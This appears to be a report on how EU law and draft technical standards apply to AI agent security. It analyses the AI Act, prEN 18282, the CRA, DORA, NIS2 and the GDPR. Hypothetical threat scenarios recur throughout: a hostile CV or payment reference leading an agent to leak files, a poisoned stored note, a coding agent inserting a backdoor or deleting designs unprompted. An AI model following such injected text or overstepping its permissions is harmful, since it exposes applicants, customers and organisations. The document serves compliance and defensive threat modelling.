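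Drift can also start in another system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk, and a second uses those estimates to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A routine update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second may then perform worse because its developers tested it with the old estimates. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, but the combination behaves differently. The recruitment agent would have the same problem if it relied on scores from a supplier's online skills test.

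### Does the Act fit agents?

Nannini and colleagues think the existing framework addresses the risks of agents in principle. The legislators regulated what AI systems do rather than particular designs, so that they wouldn't have to rewrite the definitions whenever the technology changed. On this reading, Article 15 covers prompt injection even though it doesn't name it.

In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it falls short in practice. Both work at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. They object that Article 15's list of attacks includes familiar ones but omits prompt injection. They also think the Act treats robustness too narrowly, as a matter of technical backups, even though an agent's objectives can shift gradually.

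On these two points, they give the examples in Article 15 too much weight. The list of attacks isn't exhaustive, and backups are only one way robustness "may be achieved". The general duties cover a hostile CV and could cover a gradual change in the agent's goals.

Their criticism of the stop button is stronger. Article 14 assumes that a person can halt a system in a safe state, but an agent may act before anyone reacts, and some actions are irreversible. Stopping the recruitment agent wouldn't retrieve a file it had already emailed. The company can meet the purpose of Article 14 only by putting controls before the irreversible step, such as a check at the mail server. The Act allows this, since oversight measures must suit the system's autonomy and risks, but it gives providers little guidance on choosing those measures.

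Gardhouse and Oueslati also point out that many private employers don't have to complete the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which deployers of some other high-risk systems must complete before use. A private company that bought a recruitment agent could therefore depend heavily on the vendor's analysis. The vendor knows the software but may not know that the customer's service account can open every file.

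The two papers disagree less than the second one's title suggests. Both treat the Act as covering agents and call for more detailed rules for applying it. The Act's general wording is broad enough for an authority to act against a company that ignored prompt injection, but it is less useful to a company that wants to know beforehand whether its controls are sufficient. Technical standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail.

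#### Guidance from the Commission

The Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary" in its answers to frequently asked questions. As of early 2026, Nannini and colleagues had found no guidance specifically on agents from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees much of the Act. The AI Office has sought outside help with evaluating agents' safety and security.

The Commission's final transparency guidelines followed in July 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), they contain wording on AI agents. The guidelines explain when people must be told that they are dealing with AI, so they don't settle how to protect an agent's memory or tools.

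The July amendment also added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a list of codes that organisations assessing high-risk systems can use to show which technologies they are qualified to assess. The code creates no security duty for the recruitment company.

The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* announced further guidelines for 2026, including on the high-risk requirements and on reporting serious incidents. Schnurr adds that guidelines on substantial modification and on how suppliers and customers divide responsibilities were in preparation in June. The recruitment company should check for final versions of these guidelines before it completes its conformity assessment, and record in its threat register which version it used.

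## Whether technical standards fill in the detail

Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate, and the two most relevant drafts of the EU's harmonised standards are unlikely to set one either. These drafts, both dated May 2026, are prEN 18282 on cybersecurity and prEN 18228 on risk management ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Both would affect which threats the recruitment company has to record.

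### How a harmonised standard works

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications. For high-risk AI systems, this happens in five steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft. This stage is called the enquiry.
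4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity only after the fifth step. Authorities then assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to prove compliance another way.

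Article 15 requires the recruitment agent to be "resilient" to attack. An inspector can check this only indirectly, by looking at whether the company listed the threats, chose a measure for each, set a pass mark before testing and kept the results. A company could complete all these steps with weak tests, so a full set of documents doesn't prove that the agent is secure.

### A threat model by another name

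The draft of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to support Article 15(5). It never calls its procedure threat modelling, at least in its headings, but the steps are nearly the same:

| Clause | Subject | What the recruitment company already has |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Circumstances and assets | The inventory and list of attackers |
| 7 | AI-specific vulnerabilities | Notes on where a stranger's text reaches the model |
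| 8 | Threats | The false note, the leaked file and the changed criteria |
| 9 | Risks and their acceptance | The ranking and the signed acceptances |
| 10 | Measures | Per-task permissions, source labels and other controls |
| 11 | Testing | The test table, pass marks and triggers for a new review |
| 12 | Documentation | The threat register |

A company that has done the work described in earlier sections would therefore need to rearrange its records more than start again.

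The free sample of the draft contains only the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions. Clauses 4 to 12 and all the annexes are behind a paywall, so the sample includes none of the requirements. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), costs at least €149.80. Annex ZA, which is also missing from the sample, matches the draft to the Act's requirements and so indicates what the presumption of conformity would cover.

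The table of contents shows that Clause 10 has about eleven pages of detailed subclauses on data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. These are the five items listed in Article 15. Threats related to generative AI, including language models, get a single subclause of about a page.

Each of the five also has separate headings for measures that prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. Applied to the false note about a certificate, these could mean:

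- **Prevent:** the agent doesn't save an outside claim as a manager's preference.
- **Detect:** software notices that a ranking changed when the job requirements didn't.
- **Respond:** the agent stops using the note while somebody investigates.
- **Resolve:** the team deletes the note and everything the agent derived from it.
- **Control:** unconfirmed notes can't affect scores, so the next false note does less damage.

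The subclause on generative AI has no such headings. No heading in the testing clause mentions prompt injection either, though the sections on adversarial testing and red-team testing (in which people attack the system as a real attacker would) could cover it. Page counts are weak evidence, because a short subclause can refer back to longer ones, but a page is not much space for prompt injection, the main way to attack a deployed agent.

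### What the definitions add

The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, neither of which the Act mentions. Its definition of indirect injection covers instructions in documents, web content and retrieved information, so the doctored CV clearly fits.

The false note doesn't fit as well, because the covering email contained a claim but no instruction. The note is closer to the draft's definition of data poisoning, which begins with training data but adds "poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes". Inference means running the model, so the definition could cover notes the agent retrieves. The draft's definition is therefore broader than the likely meaning of "data poisoning" in the Act.

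However, the draft is inconsistent, because its scope still describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training dataset. If the measures in clause 10 follow the scope, they may cover cleaning training data in detail but barely address an agent's notes. A standard also can't change what the Act means. The company should use the broader definition whichever reading a court adopts, because it describes a real threat.

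The draft also helps with leaks. CEN-CENELEC defines "model input theft" as the unauthorised access, extraction or disclosure of model input. A rival's file becomes model input once the agent opens it, so emailing it to another applicant fits this definition well. The draft's separate examples of confidentiality attacks concern training data, model parameters and hidden instructions, not files in a company's database.

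| Threat | Closest definition in prEN 18282 | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| False note changes later rankings | Data poisoning | The scope mentions only training data |
| Rival's file sent to an applicant | Indirect prompt injection; model input theft | Limits on database access may be out of scope |
| CV changes the ranking criteria | Indirect prompt injection | Generative AI gets only about a page |
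| Hiring manager obtains forbidden files | Direct prompt injection | The draft aims at "unauthorized third parties", and the manager is an employee |
| Agent pesters a referee | None | There is no attacker |

### Are tool permissions in scope?

The draft covers only security problems specific to AI, not the conventional cybersecurity that still applies to the infrastructure around an AI system. It defines conventional cybersecurity as "non-AI-specific cybersecurity", which doesn't help readers decide where the boundary between the two lies.

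This matters for the service account that can open every applicant's file. On a narrow reading, the account is ordinary IT, since companies were limiting database access long before they had language models and other standards explain how to do it. No heading in the draft mentions agents, tools, permissions or planning.

There is also a good case for including a service account with too much access. The draft covers AI systems' interaction with their operational environment, and it defines an "operational vulnerability" as a weakness in the environment, configuration or use of an AI system, which describes such an account. An experienced HR clerk might safely have access to every file, but giving the agent the same access is dangerous because a sentence in a CV can redirect it, a weakness specific to language models.

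The second reading is better, but the company shouldn't rely on it. If the final standard leaves out tool permissions, following it won't create a presumption of conformity for them. The company would still have to show under Article 15 that its permissions are appropriate, and would still need a threat list such as OWASP's to find the ways an agent can misuse its tools.

Two principles in the draft's introduction suit agents fairly well. The first is that nobody can eliminate every risk. The second is that a provider may use an alternative measure when a particular technique isn't reasonably attainable, if it justifies this in the technical documentation. The recruitment company could explain that it can't reliably stop the model from following instructions in hostile text, so it limits which files the agent can open and who can receive them.

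### Risk management under prEN 18228

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, covers the wider process that the security work is part of. It applies to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and takes some of its terms from a medical device standard. The provider identifies hazards and risk scenarios, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and keeps checking them after launch.

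Product safety engineers separate a source of harm from the events that lead to it. For the rival's file, the chain could look like this:

1. **Hazard:** the agent can read every applicant's address and can send email.
2. **Risk scenario:** a hostile CV makes it send one applicant's file to another.
3. **Hazardous situation:** a stranger has the applicant's address.
4. **Harm:** the applicant loses their privacy, and the stranger might turn up at their home.

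This is useful because a security team often stops at the second step. Working through the fourth step makes the team ask who gets hurt and how badly, which it must know to rank the threat.

The draft's definition of foreseeable misuse also settles some cases that prEN 18282 leaves open. Misuse can be intentional and can come from any relevant type of user, so it can include a hiring manager who uses the agent to get forbidden files. It can also result from interaction with other AI systems, so if the calendar supplier replaced its tool with an agent, the company would have to consider how the two agents might affect each other.

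Risks to the organisation itself are out of scope. For example, an attacker who traps the agent in a loop and runs up a large bill from the model supplier has harmed only the organisation. The same attack is in scope if it delays the agent so long that some applicants miss their chance of an interview.

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The cybersecurity draft is meant to provide objective criteria for judging measures, but its subclause on acceptance criteria for tests is less than a page long. The company will probably still have to choose and defend its own thresholds.

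A provider won't necessarily have to adopt the newest defences. The definition of "state of the art" in prEN 18228 refers to generally accepted good practice and doesn't necessarily include research at an experimental stage. The provider could reasonably argue that this doesn't yet include a design such as CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any CVs. That argument would be much harder to make about least privilege.

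As with the other draft, the free sample ends partway through the definitions. It shows only the headings for the requirements in clauses 4 to 12 and for the annex of example hazards.

### Where the standards stand at the end of 2026

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026. By then, the only harmonised standard for the Act was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July, and Digital Policy Alert dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The standard covers the procedures of organisations that provide AI systems, so it doesn't explain how to protect a particular agent from a hostile CV.

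The two drafts have moved more slowly:

- **prEN 18282** went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in its catalogue entry. The German comment period ended on 15 July. The same entry forecasts publication on 12 January 2027.
- **prEN 18228** was ready in December 2025, and its drafters sent it to the Commission before the enquiry, as reported in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation. For the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026.

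In October, the European Parliament's researchers still described the remaining standards as under development. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, also lists both drafts as under development. Neither source gives the result of an enquiry vote.

Those results matter more than usual because CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. Even if somebody points out that the draft's two descriptions of data poisoning don't match, the first edition could still contain both. This is a drawback of moving faster, although a company preparing for December 2027 may prefer an imperfect standard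 to none.

The process has also drawn criticism for its lack of openness. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make it more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal about eleven weeks after its publication was announced. If prEN 18282 keeps to its forecast and takes equally long, companies could rely on it from about the end of March 2027. That would leave eight months before the high-risk rules apply to recruitment agents. Since the project has already missed several dates, the company should start working from the draft now and check the final text later.

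### Standards from other bodies

ISO/IEC 27090 is international guidance on security threats to AI systems. The European draft cites it, also as a draft, and adapts its definitions of data poisoning and model theft. The European draft lists its changes to the data poisoning definition, and they don't include the words about inference and retrieval, so those words probably come from the international text. That would mean both documents cover an agent's stored notes to some extent.

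ETSI, another European standards body, is more helpful on tool permissions. Its EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. Developers and operators must limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function, and assess the risks of those permissions. The standard also calls for threat modelling. None of its 13 principles is specifically about memory or planning.

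In the United States, one of two relevant NIST projects is Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), which adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. The plan published in August 2025 included one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. The catalogue already contains least privilege, so an overlay can explain how to apply it to an agent's tools.

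NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, is a programme of work, not a standard. It includes research on agents' identity and authorisation, which determine what a tool call may do and on whose behalf. A month earlier, NIST asked the public about securing agents, including those that pursue the wrong objective without any attacker. That question is the part of this work closest to the problem of the pestered referee.

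| Document | Memory | Tool permissions | Planning | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Through retrieved data | Doubtful | Only through prompt injection | No; it is a draft |
| prEN 18228 | Only as a general risk | Only as a general risk | Only as a general risk | No; it is a draft |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Probably through retrieved data | Not in its stated scope | Not in its stated scope | No; it is guidance |
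| ETSI EN 304 223 | No separate principle | Named | No separate principle | No; it is voluntary |
| NIST COSAiS | No separate overlay | Through least privilege | No separate overlay | Not by itself, though US federal agencies must use the underlying catalogue |
| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | Not a main theme | Through identity and authorisation | Raised in a public consultation | No |

A customer can make any of these documents binding by writing it into a contract. For the recruitment company, the most useful addition to prEN 18282 is ETSI's rule on permissions, because it applies directly to the service account. Following that rule would give the company a published requirement to cite when an inspector asks why the agent can open only one applicant's file at a time, but it wouldn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

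## Which other EU laws apply to agent security

Most agents aren't high-risk, so the AI Act's security requirements don't apply to them. Four other EU laws may still require somebody to assess threats to an agent and report attacks on it. Which of them apply depends on whether somebody sells the agent as a product (the Cyber Resilience Act), which organisation uses it (NIS2 and DORA) and whether it handles personal data (the GDPR). A high-risk agent can come under all four as well as the AI Act.

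Legislators wrote these laws without agents in mind. *Security, privacy, and agentic AI in a regulatory view* (Zhang and Maharjan, 2026) reviews 24 EU documents on AI from 2024 and 2025. The term "agentic AI" first appeared in these documents in October 2025, and they contained few security rules for specific kinds of AI.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software products, including standalone software, that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess each product's cybersecurity risks, design the product to address them, and handle vulnerabilities for a support period, usually at least five years.

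The European Commission approved guidance on the CRA in July 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers should judge risk by the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use, even if their own appetite for risk differs. A vendor of AI recruitment agents therefore couldn't accept leaks of applicants' files just because its managers found them tolerable. The guidance isn't binding, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* explains that formal adoption has to wait until all the language versions are available.

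The CRA also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. This requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, so limiting what a prompt injection can do should count towards meeting it. As with Article 15 of the AI Act, the requirement can't sensibly mean that a product must be immune to prompt injection.

#### Agents offered only as a remote service

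Under the guidance, the CRA covers software that runs on the user's side, such as a downloaded coding agent or a browser extension, but generally not an agent that customers reach only through a web browser. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), published a month before the guidance, says most AI agents fall within the CRA. That now looks too broad, because many companies sell agents only as web services.

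Software on a remote server does count as part of a product if it meets three conditions:

- it processes data at a distance
- the product would lose one of its functions without it
- the manufacturer designed and developed it, or took responsibility for somebody else doing so

The same agent could therefore be covered when it supports a phone app but not when it runs on a website. A rented language model would usually not meet the third condition. Sorena's *Cyber Resilience Act*, which summarises an earlier draft of the guidance, says a manufacturer should treat such an outside service more like a component and assess the risks it brings.

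#### Reporting and dates

The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they have 24 hours from learning of the problem to send an early warning, and 72 hours to follow it with a fuller report. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

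The CRA's other main duties start on 11 December 2027, and the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act didn't change that date. For the 15 months before then, manufacturers have to report attacks that exploit weaknesses in their products, but the CRA doesn't yet require them to look for those weaknesses.

Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that products on the market before December 2027 are generally exempt from the other duties unless someone substantially modifies them later. The reporting duty still applies to them. Under the guidance, an update can be a substantial modification if it changes data flows or adds outside connections in ways not foreseen in the original risk assessment. Giving an installed agent a new email tool could easily do both.

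#### The link to Article 15 of the AI Act

Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's security requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity has to cover the Article 15 requirements. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find.

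The rule leaves out accuracy and robustness, although Mishcon de Reya describes it as covering Article 15 in general. A vendor would still have to deal with feedback loops separately.

The rule also applies only to agents that the CRA covers. A vendor that sells a recruitment agent as installed software could rely on it, but a vendor that offers the same agent through a browser would have to prove compliance with Article 15 directly, as would the recruitment company, which built its agent for its own use and doesn't sell it.

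### NIS2 and DORA

NIS2 is a directive on the security of important services. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, and classes them as "essential" or "important". Both classes must manage risks to the systems they use, including risks from suppliers and poor access control, and their senior managers must approve the security measures. Authorities supervise essential organisations more strictly than important ones.

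NIS2 would cover a hospital's recruitment agent, but probably not the same agent at a recruitment company, because recruitment isn't a listed sector. It can also apply to larger vendors of web-based agents as cloud service providers, which partly makes up for the CRA's limits. The details depend on national law, and the Commission proposed amendments in January 2026.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) replaces NIS2's equivalent rules for banks, insurers and most other financial firms. These firms must identify their IT systems and the risks to those systems, test their defences, and keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers. A bank is still responsible for its compliance when a supplier runs the agent.

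DORA affects most suppliers through those contracts, which must cover matters such as data protection and help during an incident. EU supervisors also directly oversee the most critical suppliers. They had designated 19 by the end of 2025, according to PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026). A small company that supplies one tool to a bank's agent is unlikely to be among them, so the bank has to check that company itself.

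### The GDPR and the Spanish guidance

The GDPR applies to far more agents than the other three laws because most agents read names, emails or other personal data. Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, and regular tests of whether they work. These duties apply to the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and to any processor that handles it for the controller.

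The Spanish data protection authority applied these rules to agents in AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page guide. It covers organisations that use agents to process personal data, but not private use at home. The threats fall into two groups:

- **Authorised processing** can cause harm when a company doesn't separate an agent's memories, keeps data too long, fails to filter unstructured text or loses control of the agent's reasoning.
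- **Unauthorised processing** includes prompt injection and illicit access to the agent's memory.

In this division, the false preference fits better under the failure to filter unstructured text than under prompt injection, because it doesn't rely on a hidden instruction. The AEPD treats the failure to filter as the organisation's own weakness.

Many of the AEPD's measures match controls in the recruitment company's threat model. They include separate memories, strict retention periods, checks on the parameters of tool calls, privilege management, and hard limits on the number of steps. The guide's first governance measure is to accept that the agent may fail. The guide also has a section on a "Rule of 2", apparently the design rule from Meta.

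The guide is the closest thing to official EU advice on threats to an agent's memory, tools and planning, and it applies whether or not the agent is high-risk. It doesn't assess particular agents or bind authorities in other countries.

Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) says that adding an agent to an existing process will often change the processing enough to require a new compliance assessment. For example, an assessment of how recruiters read CVs by hand wouldn't consider the risk that an agent might follow instructions written in a CV.

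### Three agents compared

**The recruitment agent** handles applicants' data, so the company has GDPR duties now and high-risk duties under the AI Act from December 2027. Sending a rival's file to an applicant would be a personal data breach. The false preference might be one too, because it changes applicants' scores and the GDPR's definition includes unlawful alteration of personal data. That argument is weaker because the agent calculates the scores itself.

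**The bank's customer-service agent** answers questions about accounts on a website and in a phone app. In a hypothetical attack, a criminal sends a customer a tiny payment with hidden instructions in the payment reference. When the customer asks about recent payments, the agent reads the reference and sends the transaction history to the criminal. DORA and the GDPR both apply. The CRA may also apply, because the Commission's guidance uses a mobile banking app as an example. The agent wouldn't be high-risk under the AI Act unless it did something like assess creditworthiness.

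**The internal coding agent** belongs to a company that sells accounting software for customers to install. The CRA doesn't cover the agent, because the company built it for its own staff, but it does cover the accounting software. If hostile text in a project file made the agent add a backdoor to that software, the company would be responsible as the software's manufacturer. The CRA's definition of a severe incident includes events that could put malicious code into a product, so the company might have to report the attack before any customer suffered harm.

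| Agent and law | Who must assess the threat | Who must report an attack | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment: GDPR | The company, as controller | The company, to the data protection authority | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
| Recruitment: AI Act, from December 2027 | The company, as provider | The company, to the market surveillance authority | 15 days for most serious incidents |
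| Bank: DORA | The bank | The bank, to its financial supervisor | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it |
| Bank: GDPR | The bank, as controller | The bank, to the data protection authority | 72 hours, with the same exception |
| Bank's phone app: CRA | The bank, as manufacturer, from December 2027 | The bank, to the national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 |
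| Accounting software: CRA | The software company, as manufacturer, from December 2027 | The software company, to the same bodies | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 |
| Coding: NIS2, if the company is in a covered sector | The software company | The software company, to the incident response team or national authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later |
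| Coding: GDPR, if the agent can reach personal data | The software company, as controller or processor | The controller, to the data protection authority; a processor tells the controller | 72 hours for the controller; a processor without undue delay |

If a breach is likely to put people at high risk, the controller must also tell them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches to authorities from 72 hours to 96 and requiring these reports only for high-risk breaches. Companies should therefore check which rule is in force before they write their procedures.

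### Where duties overlap

The payment reference attack could require three reports, each with a different deadline and recipient. DORA's deadline is the hardest to meet, because four hours is very little time to work out why an agent sent something. The bank should decide beforehand which agent failures would count as major incidents.

AFME, a trade association for banks, complains in *Guidance on the interplay between DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act* that the two laws duplicate requirements for vulnerability management, risk assessment, documentation and incident reporting. It wants exemptions from the duplicate CRA rules, or at least for proof of compliance with DORA to count under the CRA. That would save work, but evidence for one law isn't always enough for the other, because DORA protects the bank's operations and the CRA protects whoever installs the app. The Commission may issue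 guidance on how the CRA interacts with DORA and the AI Act, according to Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

An organisation can still use one threat model for several laws. The bank could describe the payment reference attack once, then record the harm to its services for DORA, to customers' privacy for the GDPR and to the app's security for the CRA.

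### Where a threat falls between parties

Excess permissions are the threat that each party can most easily leave to another. A customer might connect an installed agent to an account that can open every file. The CRA requires the vendor to have considered foreseeable use, but it doesn't require the customer to limit the account. The GDPR does if the files contain personal data. If they contain only product designs and the customer isn't covered by NIS2 or DORA, none of the four laws requires the customer to reduce the agent's access.

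Free open-source tools create another gap. The CRA largely exempts open-source software shared outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such a tool into a product must check it and normally report vulnerabilities to its maintainer. But a company that adds one to an in-house agent isn't a manufacturer, so the CRA doesn't require it to check the tool.

Responsibility for personal data can also be unclear. A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026) notes that the roles of controller and processor need specific analysis when an agent acts autonomously. The recruitment company's calendar supplier is normally a processor, and must tell the company about a breach "without undue delay". The GDPR doesn't set a deadline in hours, so the company should put one in the contract. If the supplier used interview data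 for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use, but the company would still have to explain why it sent the data.

### Harm from normal operation

Nannini and colleagues claim that no preventive safety rules cover harm that agents cause in normal operation, unless the agents are high-risk. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) doesn't cover it because the Act deals only with cybersecurity.

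The claim is too broad. The same paper calls the GDPR a near-universal obligation for agents, and the GDPR requires companies to build in data protection before they start processing personal data. The paper also notes that the AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities apply to agents below the high-risk threshold. DORA requires banks to plan for failures of their agents as well as attacks on them.

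The General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products, requires manufacturers to assess risks to consumers' health and safety before sale, including risks from a product's learning functions where relevant. The AI Act's recitals describe it as a safety net for AI systems related to products that aren't high-risk. It would be relevant to an agent in a child's toy, for example, but it doesn't cover a tool that a company builds for its own staff.

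The claim is right about a narrower group of agents. Suppose the internal coding agent classifies an old set of product designs as clutter and deletes it. Nobody attacked the agent, the designs contain no personal data, and NIS2 doesn't cover the company. None of these laws would have required the company to consider that risk before giving the agent permission to delete files. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals after the harm and wouldn't pay for a company's lost designs.
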